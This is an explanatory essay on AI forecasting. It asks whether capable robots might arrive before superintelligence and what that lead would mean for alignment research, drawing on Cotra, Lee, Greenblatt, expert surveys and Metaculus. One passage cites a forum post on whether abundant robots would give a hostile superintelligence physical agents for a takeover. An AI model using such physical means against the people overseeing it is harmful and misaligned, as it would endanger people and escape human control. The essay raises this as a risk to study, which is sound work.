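# How much time for alignment research if capable robots arrive before superintelligence

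## What the lead time is and when it counts as a gain

If robots that can do most manual work arrive before superintelligence, the lead time is the number of years between the two. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive work. Machines may match people at manual work and at thinking in different decades, because a program's owner can copy it at will, while a robot also needs a body that someone has to build, power and repair. The order could matter for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of that research looks ahead to superintelligence, whose mistakes people might no longer be able to spot or correct.

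### Superintelligence, robots and the sign of the lead

Whether capable robots will arrive before superintelligence is an open question only if superintelligence is defined by cognitive ability alone. Some definitions are broader. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Read literally, that includes digging, welding and soldiering, so an AI could not qualify without robots that can do such work. Capable robots would then arrive first, or at the same time, by definition. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at the human level across the board, can have the same flaw. Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts, includes a robotic assembly test in its criteria for "general AI", according to the copy of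 those criteria at Longterm Wiki.

A capable robot is one that can do most manual tasks a person can do, reliably and without a human operator. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, counts a robot as autonomous when it perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts without human control. The large majority of industrial robots don't qualify, Epoch notes, because they follow scripts or a remote operator. Epoch includes robots of any shape, so an arm, a drone or a wheeled platform counts as much as a humanoid if it does the task.

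Write T_R for the date on which capable robots arrive and T_S for the date on which superintelligence arrives. The lead time is

L = T_S − T_R

The lead time, L, is positive when robots arrive before superintelligence. If robots arrive in 2034 and superintelligence in 2037, L is plus three years. If the dates are swapped, L is minus three years.

Small changes in what counts as arrival can shift these dates a lot. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She is referring to AI milestones, and the arrival of capable robots is, if anything, less precisely defined.

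### Three dates for the arrival of robots

The earliest date one could pick is when a working prototype exists, meaning one machine, or a few dozen, that can do most manual tasks unaided. A later date is when there are robots at scale, meaning enough capable robots to replace a large share of human physical labour. Self-sufficient AI comes later still on most accounts. Cotra uses this term for AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

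Cotra and Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about how long it would take to get from a capable prototype to mass deployment. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, allows 10 to 20 years between a prototype with all the abilities of a human body and a world with 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He is cautious partly because of what happened with delivery robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where Starship's sidewalk robots were delivering lunches, and he wrote that such machines seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee cannot identify a missing hardware breakthrough that would explain why. He suspects the reasons are repair costs, the human labour the robots still need, and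 thin margins. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a stronger and more general claim, that getting a technology to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

Even people who expect explosive growth allow for some delay in producing robots at scale. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply once they build their own factories, says a newly trained AI can immediately run as millions of copies, whereas the first million perfect humanoids would take years to produce.

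Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, but these are not very useful. In her reply to Lee, Cotra leans towards thinking that the main problem is their control software. If she is right, a better program could make many existing robots useful at about the same time, which would shorten the wait between prototype and fleet. Lee thinks the bodies themselves fall short, especially in the hands but also in durability, since a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will not pay for itself. On his view, the count of 10 to 20 years has not begun.

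The gap between robots at scale and self-sufficient AI depends on the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a fixed robot or unloading a self-driving truck. Most physical labour in those jobs would be automated, but people would still be indispensable because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. If production depends on a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee thinks tens of millions of people might be needed to keep such an economy going, while Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could do it. Cotra also points out that self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to maintain power plants through robots and still not be self-sufficient, because people have kept that job for themselves.

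Self-sufficiency also differs from the other two milestones in that robots are only one way to reach it. Cotra considers it plausible that superintelligent systems in a data centre would direct laboratory work to develop tiny self-replicating machines, bypassing humanoid robots. In that case, superintelligence would come before self-sufficient AI, so a lead time based on this milestone would be negative regardless of progress in robotics.

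A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice matters. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040 and the robot milestones fall as follows, with 13 years between prototype and scale, which is within Lee's range.

| Robot milestone | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2030 | +10 years |
| Robots at scale | 2043 | −3 years |
| Self-sufficient AI | 2050 | −10 years |

Two historians could agree on every event, yet one could write that robots came a decade before superintelligence and the other that they came a decade after it, depending on which row they count from. In its plain sense, the lead starts with the first capable robots, the top row. The second row is usually the better choice for questions about how robots affect jobs, supply chains or armies. A claim about the lead is hard to assess until we know which row it uses.

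### The interval and the usable gain

Early robots do not by themselves postpone superintelligence, so a long lead does not necessarily mean extra time for alignment research. The time left for research before superintelligence runs from today to T_S, whatever the value of T_R. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2037 regardless of what roboticists do. If capable robots arrive in 2040, the lead is minus three years; if they arrive in 2034, it is plus three. The lead is six years longer in the second case, but alignment researchers have the same amount of time in both.

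The quantity of interest is the usable gain: the extra alignment progress made because robots came early, compared with a world in which they did not. If r(t) is the rate of progress in alignment research at time t, the progress made by the arrival of superintelligence is

A = ∫ r(t) dt, taken from today to T_S

and the usable gain is A in the world with early robots minus A in the world without them. Early robots can raise A by delaying superintelligence, which makes T_S later, or by making alignment work more productive, which makes r larger. They can also change what governments and companies do, and that could move either quantity.

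The gain can be much smaller than the lead. Suppose robots arrive in 2034 and speed up alignment research by 10% until superintelligence arrives in 2037. The lead is three years, but the gain is less than four months of research at the ordinary rate. If robots instead delay superintelligence by six months and don't speed up research, the gain is six months of research, whether the lead is two years or ten.

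The gain could be zero or negative. Forethought expects an economy of self-replicating robots to rapidly increase the world's supply of energy and computing power, and more computing power would tend to make T_S earlier. Robots may also do harm that A does not measure. The forum post *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?* raises the possibility that a world full of robots would give a hostile artificial superintelligence (ASI) physical agents ready for use. The world might then be no safer even if alignment research had advanced further.

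The robot milestone that matters may depend on the route. A legislature could react to a convincing prototype on the evening news, but robots would probably have to exist in very large numbers before they drew enough capital or chips away from AI development to slow it down. In the invented history above, the prototype arrives ten years before superintelligence and robots at scale arrive after it, so the political route might be available but not the economic one.

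### What forecasters have and have not estimated

Most people who have written about whether AI will automate cognitive or physical work first expect cognitive work to come first. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* observes that fast progress in robotics comes after powerful AI in most narrative accounts of the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in AI capability that could follow once AI does AI research. Forethought says machines will take over physical tasks after cognitive ones, mainly because data on physical work is expensive to collect and the real world presents many practical obstacles that software avoids. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarises, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pictures car factories converted to make robots, with superintelligences in a data centre steering the machines as they weld and build.

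In several of these accounts, the robots come after advanced AI because it makes them capable. In Cotra's newsletter, AI research is automated first, and the resulting systems then learn robot control, mining and chip manufacture from far less data than today's systems need. If T_R depends on highly advanced AI in this way, a long positive lead is close to impossible, because it would require robots that became capable without that help.

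Direct estimates of a positive lead are correspondingly scarce, and nobody appears to have published one in years. The forum post on takeover risk considers a world in which trillions of general-purpose robots arrive before AGI, and reports that a search for discussions of how this would change the danger found "scarcely anything". The list of AGI questions on Metaculus includes one on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, but none on whether capable robots will come before superintelligence.

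Forecasters have published intervals between other milestones. On Metaculus in 2026, 357 forecasters put the time from "weak" AGI, the less demanding of the platform's two standards, to the first superintelligence at 28.1 months, with a range of 8.45 to 117 months. Both milestones are cognitive, but the figure shows how much a loose definition of the endpoint matters, since by this estimate a lead measured to weak AGI would be more than two years shorter than one measured to superintelligence. The newsletter Second Thoughts comes closer to the subject, claiming that highly capable robots will follow "within a few years at most" once AI can handle most knowledge work. That interval assumes the opposite order, with robots arriving second, and someone defending the claim in the comments conceded that "this is all handwaving".

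Estimating the lead therefore means subtracting one forecast from another, but the gap between two median dates can differ from the median wait between the events. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on software engineering (SWE) that includes forecasts, explains that the gap overstates the median wait when milestones come in a fixed order, because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time and these long tails compound. In the post's example, the first milestone is parity in AI research, the point at which losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the people, and the second is AI that outperforms top experts at remote work. The two medians are about 3.5 years apart, but the median wait, provided that parity arrives before 2035, is about 1.75 years.

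Robots and superintelligence could arrive in either order, so subtracting their median dates can overstate or understate the lead. Suppose three futures are equally likely: robots arrive in 2030 and superintelligence in 2040, robots in 2040 and superintelligence in 2035, or robots in 2050 and superintelligence in 2045. The median date is 2040 for both, so subtraction gives a lead of zero. But the lead is plus ten years in the first future and minus five in the other two, so the median lead is minus five years, and there is a one-in-three chance of a decade with robots and without superintelligence. The two median dates therefore determine neither the probability that robots come first nor the length of the lead if they do.

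## Forecasts that date both automated research and automated industry

Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt have each forecast when AI research will be automated and when the industry behind it will be. These forecasts are about as close as anyone has come to dating both superintelligence and robots. Cotra devised the milestones, and Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, borrowed the idea for his own forecasts, so their dates are roughly comparable. Both expect research to be automated first and industry a few years later. But none of their milestones is superintelligence or the arrival of capable robots, and the gap matters a good deal.

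### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra had seen how loosely people use the term AGI. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, about a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists thought it would probably arrive by 2030. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they switched to a much milder definition of AGI.

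In Planned Obsolescence, she proposes milestones that are harder to weaken. They are based on how far output in a sector of the economy would fall if every human in it stopped working. That figure has always been 100%. Farmers have tractors and combine harvesters, but without farmers the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve.

Adequacy is the first point at which machines could produce anything at all without people. Parity comes when losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people would. Supremacy comes when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, where computers alone would win more games per dollar than teams of computers and people.

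The output lost by removing people and the output lost by removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Giving up farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, yet the machinery is nowhere near adequacy, since removing the farmers would cut yields by 100%. If losing the people in some future sector would cut output by 70% and losing the AIs would cut it by 80%, that sector would have passed parity but would still need its people.

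Cotra applies the three tests to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything that goes into building and running AI, including chips, chip factories, the factories' suppliers and power plants. The table shows her medians as Greenblatt reports them, and the other entries come from her reasoning in early 2026.

| Milestone | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | within a couple of years | after research supremacy |
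| Parity | early 2030 (median) | mid-2032 (median) |
| Supremacy | within a year of research parity | after production parity |

She thinks research adequacy is close and would not be astonished if it had already been reached. Her best guess was that it had not. If AI companies handed all their research to large teams of agents, she expected the agents to get badly stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But agents can already run for a long time, direct other agents and leave notes for one another, so tens of thousands of them might move the field forward a little over years of writing terrible code. People probably won't notice when AIs reach research adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that were barely able to do it.

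She estimates that reaching parity would take another couple of years after that. The field would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers, up from thousands today, and she expects the acceleration to bring research supremacy within another year.

Cotra thinks that once AIs can learn physical work from little data, reaching the production milestones will mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to operate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025, she said that probably in the early 2030s AI would beat the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. Such AI could use human labour to build its first robots, and "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years" it would control enough of them to run and repair the chip factories and gather the raw materials. She was quite unsure how hard this would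 be.

A year or two is very little time in heavy industry, and the estimate depends on companies adopting the technology quickly. Cotra doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs had the necessary abilities. Regulators watch the industry less closely than they watch consumer businesses, its managers like new technology, and an AI company with slow suppliers could take over their work and automate it. If the abilities take several more years to develop, she expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the supply chain by then, so the newest ones could be installed quickly.

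### The dates, and what they are dates of

Greenblatt published his forecasts in April 2026. He defines research parity as the point where the leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research than going back to the AI of 2020. His physical milestone is broader than Cotra's production parity. It covers all the work of maintaining and improving the AI supply chain, from mining and construction to energy research, and all the work of winning a war, including strategy and logistics. It requires fully autonomous manufacturing, though he allows a brief period for converting existing robots and factories.

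| Forecaster | Research parity | Physical parity | Gap between the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | early 2030 | mid-2032 | 2 to 2.5 years |
| Greenblatt | early 2031 | late 2034 | 3.5 to 4 years |

His physical date is more than two years later than hers. About a year of the difference comes from his later date for research parity, and some of the rest presumably comes from the addition of war. He doesn't claim much precision. He moved his dates moderately in the week before publishing them, and he gives research parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028, well before his median. The dates include the effect of ordinary regulation but mostly leave out the possibility that governments try hard to slow AI down.

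Research parity is not superintelligence, so the last column does not show a negative lead time of two to four years. When parity arrives, people could still be better than AIs at many parts of the research, and AI that matters more than one company's technical staff may be a long way from AI that is far better than the best humans at practically everything. If superintelligence comes some time after research parity, robots trail it by less than the table suggests.

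Capable robots could also arrive before production parity. A sector can reach parity only after it has reached adequacy, because if losing the people would stop all output, losing the AIs can't be worse. So at production parity, machines must already be able to do, at least badly, every manual job needed to keep producing chips and electricity. A robot that does most manual tasks might still fail at a rare but essential repair. One working prototype also counts as the arrival of capable robots, while an automated industry needs a great many machines. Specialised equipment might conceivably reach production parity without general-purpose robots, but Cotra doubts it, arguing in her debate with Lee that mining, power-plant construction, maintenance and unexpected new tasks will require them.

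Both corrections bring the lead closer to zero, and Greenblatt's forecasts give a rough idea of how close. His median for AI that outperforms top experts at remote work is about 3.5 years after his early 2031 median for research parity. That puts it in the second half of 2034, about when he expects physical parity, meaning an AI industry that barely needs people. Superintelligence would come after AI that outperforms top experts. If it took only months more, the lead would be around zero or slightly negative. If it took several years, capable robots would probably precede it, though Greenblatt doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

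The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, gives a date for superintelligence but not for robots. In their August 2026 update, its three forecasters treat an automated coder, AI at the level of top experts, and superintelligence as separate milestones. Their dates for superintelligence can't simply be compared with Greenblatt's date for physical parity, because they forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and he doesn't.

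Their forecasts also show why it is hard to treat the two dates separately. Eli Lifland shortens his model's path from automated coder to superintelligence to account for automation in hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. His colleague Brendan Halstead thinks that, with automated hardware research included, AI is quite unlikely to take more than five years to get from automated coding to the level of top experts. If they are right, early industrial automation would make superintelligence arrive sooner and shorten any lead that robots had.

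Most of the news in 2026 has been about automating cognitive work rather than physical work. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. One of his main reasons was that AIs had completed software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. On these projects, an AI can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat, so no single mistake ruins the work. Factories offer fewer chances to test and retry this way. If a robot drops a tray of silicon wafers, for example, it destroys the wafers and needs another tray to try again.

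Cotra also found that AI was progressing faster than she had forecast. In January 2026 her median forecast was that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours, up from about five hours. She soon thought this was too low, and explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored ten other predictions from January and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Several AI systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad and others had beaten Pokémon games, though as far as she could tell none had organised a wedding from start to finish.

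She did not shift her larger forecasts in proportion. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them unusually easy for AI, and people whose views she respects had told her in January that she was probably somewhat too bullish. Estimates of the lead time need further caution because her predictions covered games, logistics, video, game design and mathematics, none of which needed a robot. Faster progress on such tasks is some evidence for an earlier superintelligence, but it is evidence for earlier robots only to the extent that inadequate software is holding robots back.

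### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree widely on how soon automated industry will follow automated research. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, wrote that an AI population that could survive without humans might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

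Cotra's forecast of "more likely than not" by 2036 is consistent with her mid-2032 median for production parity, since it allows for a median earlier than 2036. Lee's forecast conflicts with the dates given by Cotra and Greenblatt, who both expect production parity before 2035. An industry at production parity can already run without people, though not well, and that is most of what self-sufficiency requires.

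As Cotra and Lee present it, the disagreement is partly about whether robots mainly need better bodies or better software, and partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. An AI that had read every textbook could have just as much trouble.

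Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on that work, because automating it is profitable. She adds that sufficiently general AIs might manage without the training by reading the books, doing the job badly at first and learning from their mistakes. She says her ten-year figure assumes both large gains in general intelligence and a parallel effort to automate software and physical industry, which companies have already begun.

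Lee isn't sure that automating a chip factory would be very profitable. If the factory ran no faster without its staff, the owner would save only their wages. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and she expects demand to exceed it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that a lack of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home. Lee agrees that more factories would make money, but he suspects that the obstacle to building them is the unwritten expertise, and that most of the routine manual work in a chip factory is already automated.

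He also thinks some kinds of progress are much easier to extrapolate than others. Cotra asks whether he would extend the trend, as people do with solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He would for output and cost, which follow fairly predictable curves once manufacturing gets going, but not for reliability. He recalls that ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to work out how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which turned out to be very hard to predict.

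Some human abilities might need a different kind of technology. Lee points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in several respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. They also can't manufacture a finger that heals after a cut. He accepts that clever enough AI would probably get around these limits, though perhaps only after decades of work.

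Lee's scepticism about robots pushes the lead time further below zero, because he thinks very capable AI could arrive long before capable robots. According to Cotra, he had said on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. In the debate he adds that an AI could in theory run a whole society, by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or longer before robots could replace those people cheaply. If he is right, capable robots might arrive decades after very capable AI, rather than the year or two that Cotra expects. Given Lee's dates for robots, they would arrive before superintelligence only if superintelligence also took about half a century.

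Cotra and Lee broadly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to track how fast robotic hands improve and how many humanoids manufacturers build. If hands stay poor, she would ask whether engineers don't know how to make a good one or making one isn't profitable yet, and whether $100 million would buy one. She would also follow general-purpose control software like that demonstrated by Google DeepMind, and would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if that software stopped improving. Lee would look at similar figures but focus most on cost and ease of repair. He thinks cheap, dependable humanoids with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

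Cotra and Lee would interpret the same news about specialised machines differently. Cotra counts any automation of the AI supply chain as progress towards self-sufficiency, whatever the robots look like. She would like someone to work out how many people it takes to sustain today's AIs (she guesses tens of millions) and to track the number as it shrinks. Lee expects specialised robots to do nearly all the work in many jobs with a person alongside, so fast progress in robotics without many humanoids would suggest to him that people remain essential. If a chip manufacturer cut its factory staff by nine-tenths using fixed arms and wheeled carts, Cotra would probably count that towards her forecast, while Lee could say he had expected it.

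Forecasters of AI research have better trend data than forecasters of robotics. Kokotajlo's simplest model for the AI Futures Project starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers, which he estimates at 2x, and assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. He puts the automated coder at a speed-up of 20x. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three inputs are debatable, and much of the evidence for the trend comes from surveys of an AI company's own employees. Still, neither Cotra nor Lee could offer even a rough calculation like this for robots, so their dates for physical automation probably deserve wider margins of error.

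### From two forecasts to a lead time

Greenblatt's warning about subtracting medians, in which the medians are 3.5 years apart but the median wait is 1.75 years, concerns right-skewed forecasts, where an event may come much later than expected but not much sooner. In an invented example, research parity takes 1, 3 or 8 years from now, with equal chances, and the next milestone independently takes a further 1, 3 or 8 years, also with equal chances. Each stage has a median of 3 years. The total has nine equally likely values (2, 4, 4, 6, 9, 9, 11, 11 and 16), so its median is 9 years. The milestones' median dates are therefore 6 years apart, although the median wait between them is 3 years.

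Skew explains only part of Greenblatt's figures. His 1.75 years applies only if research parity arrives before 2035, and he believes that early parity goes with fast progress afterwards. The condition therefore excludes many slow futures, which shortens the wait further. The example also concerns two cognitive milestones, and he gives no median wait between research parity and physical parity. The gap of 3.5 to 4 years between the median dates for those two milestones probably overstates the wait as well, but it's unclear by how much.

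Either robots or superintelligence could arrive first, so estimating the lead time requires the probability of each pair of dates. In a hypothetical example, robots arrive in 2030, 2034 or 2042 and superintelligence in 2029, 2032 or 2040, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% in each case. The median date for robots is 2034, two years after the median for superintelligence. If the two dates are independent, the probability of each pair is the product of the two dates' probabilities. The table gives the lead time in years and the probability for each pair.

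| | Superintelligence 2029 | Superintelligence 2032 | Superintelligence 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots 2030 | −1 (6.25%) | +2 (12.5%) | +10 (6.25%) |
| Robots 2034 | −5 (12.5%) | −2 (25%) | +6 (12.5%) |
| Robots 2042 | −13 (6.25%) | −10 (12.5%) | −2 (6.25%) |

Robots come first in three of the nine cells, with a total probability of 12.5% + 6.25% + 12.5% = 31.25%. When they do, the average lead is

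(0.125 × 2 + 0.0625 × 10 + 0.125 × 6) / 0.3125 = 5.2 years

So there is nearly one chance in three of a lead that averages about five years, even though the medians have robots arriving second.

If an early date for one event always goes with an early date for the other, and late dates likewise go together, with each date's probability unchanged, only three pairs remain: 2030 with 2029, 2034 with 2032, and 2042 with 2040. The lead is minus one year in the first pair and minus two years in the others, so robots never come first.

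The mean lead is minus 1.75 years in both versions, because the mean of a difference depends only on the two separate means. What changes is the spread, which the variance measures:

Var(L) = Var(T_R) + Var(T_S) − 2 Cov(T_R, T_S)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is large and positive when the two dates tend to be both early or both late. The larger it is, the more tightly the lead clusters around its mean. If the mean is negative, this clustering probably makes a positive lead less likely.

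If all the robot dates move two years earlier, both medians fall in 2032. With independent dates, the chance that robots come first then rises from 31.25% to 37.5%, and the chance that both arrive in the same year is 31.25%. That increase of about six percentage points is smaller than the effect of perfect correlation, which reduced the chance that robots come first to zero. The correlation matters at least as much as the medians in this example, and neither Cotra nor Greenblatt gives a figure for the correlation between robot and superintelligence dates.

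The likely size of any robot lead over superintelligence depends on what holds robots back. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that robotics is taking off for the same reasons as the rest of AI, namely large models, plenty of data and learning by imitation. If she is right that software is the main obstacle, whatever brings superintelligence early will tend to bring robots early too, and the scenario in which robots never lead is closer to the truth. Lee points to obstacles such as worn-out motors and repair bills, which better language models don't remove. Those obstacles would make the two dates more independent, but they also make his date for robots very late. Robots have a good chance of arriving first only if their hardware matures soon, independently of progress toward superintelligence, and superintelligence arrives late. Neither Cotra nor Lee expects that combination.

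## Expert surveys and prediction markets

Cotra, Greenblatt and Lee offer individual views, which a larger group might not share. Surveys and forecasting platforms have collected thousands of predicted dates for advanced AI and a few dozen for robots. But some of the best-known questions combine manual and cognitive work in a single milestone.

### AI researchers on tasks and occupations

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. The survey's fourth edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers gave their answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents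 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

The researchers answered two questions about when full automation would be possible. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other was about when every occupation could be automated. The table gives the years by which the group saw a 50% chance of each. The HLMI dates and the latest date for occupations are from Portfolio, and the earlier dates for occupations are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 edition of the survey.

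| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If respondents had taken the definitions literally, their dates for occupations could not be later than their dates for tasks, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do everything a nurse does, better and more cheaply, they can do nursing. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the difference in definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps people think of software when asked about "every task" and of physical work such as plumbing when asked about "every occupation", in which case some of the 56-year gap would reflect doubts about robots. But respondents may just as well have been thinking of customers who prefer a human, even though the question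 was only about what machines could do.

Both dates imply a limit on how late capable robots can arrive, though neither is a forecast of capable robots or of superintelligence. Machines that do every task must be able to do manual ones, so researchers who put HLMI at 2042 should expect capable robots by then at the latest. By the same reasoning, those who expect every occupation to be automatable by 2098 should expect capable robots by 2098. The survey's two limits are 56 years apart, so they don't narrow down much when capable robots will arrive.

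The format of the question matters as well as the milestone. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents gave the probability of HLMI by particular years, while others gave the years by which that probability would reach particular levels. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves (1,714 for HLMI). The average hides a great deal of disagreement. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the data, recommends with very high confidence showing the range of responses. It also recommends, with moderate confidence, merging the answers about tasks with those about occupations. Merging them may well give a better estimate of full automation, but it would remove the only contrast in the headline results that might reveal something about manual work.

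It's also unclear which way the sample leans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this one may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. But AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on. Those people tend to expect advanced AI sooner.

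### A panel that leaves out manual work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which makes repeated forecasts about AI. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Because this definition leaves out manual work, it suits a comparison with robots better than HLMI does. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

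Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% sometime after 2050. This is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 may come from different experts. Superintelligence would presumably come after AGI, so the panel's implied date for it is probably well into the second half of the century.

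Recent forecasts give some reason to think that is too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than those leaders do. If the panel's AI dates are too late and robot forecasts don't have the same bias, subtracting the robot dates from the AI dates will overstate the lead.

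### Robots on Metaculus

Forecasts for specific robot abilities are easier to interpret, but far fewer people make them. In 2026 Metaculus and Epoch AI launched a series of robotics questions, including three about when robots will be able to build something on their own. These were the Metaculus medians in October 2026.

| Robots can build | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| IKEA furniture | 21 November 2029 | 32 |
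| A personal computer | 12 February 2030 | 23 |
| A small house | August 2032 | 16 |

With so few forecasters, a handful of new ones can shift the median. In June, when 19 people had made a forecast, the Metaculus median for robots building a computer was 13 August 2030. By October, four more people had made a forecast and the median was six months earlier. The considerations listed with the question include standardised components, which make the job easier for robots, and the need to handle several parts with millimetre precision, which makes it harder.

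A robot that can build a computer may be unable to do much else. The house question is a better test of whether robots are broadly capable, since building a house takes a wide range of manual skills, but a robot that can do it might still be useless in a kitchen or a mine. The furniture and computer questions both specify commercially available robots, so a laboratory prototype would not count.

In November 2025, forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* a 40% chance. The Metaculus median of November 2029 for furniture assembly implies just over 50%. The Manifold question counts robots trained specifically to build furniture, so it could resolve to yes even if no one has made a robot that can handle unfamiliar work.

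Forecasters are more confident about cheap robots. In July 2026, 112 people on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that before 2030 a company will sell a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 that can learn new tasks from video. But many robots already cost less than that. The reasons listed with the forecast include uncertainty about the resolution criteria, which favors a yes, and robots' continued need for human teleoperation to learn complex tasks, which favors a no. A robot that learned a few simple chores from video might count as a yes and still be far from doing most manual work.

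On other questions in the series, about scale, Metaculus forecasters give a 60% chance that a company or state will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. They give a 25% chance that Russian or Ukrainian forces will deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in a single year before 2031. One consideration given is that Ukraine alone used about 15,000 in 2025 and expected to use 30,000 in 2026. Going from 30,000 to a million by 2030 would take about five doublings in four years. Those vehicles would not necessarily be capable robots, because an unmanned vehicle can have a remote driver.

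### A robot test inside "general AI"

Metaculus also has forecasts for general AI from nearly two thousand people. In October 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first "general AI system". The second standard is more demanding and appears to include a robotic assembly test, so the 38 months between the medians may reflect expected progress in robotics as well as in thinking.

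Suppose T_C is the date on which an AI can pass the cognitive parts of the "general AI" test, and T_A the date on which one can pass the assembly part. General AI requires both, so its date, T_G, satisfies

T_G ≥ max(T_C, T_A)

Robots must pass the assembly test (T_A) by the time general AI arrives (T_G), so a consistent forecaster whose median for T_G is November 2030 must have a median for T_A of November 2030 or earlier. The February 2030 date for building a computer is reasonably consistent with this.

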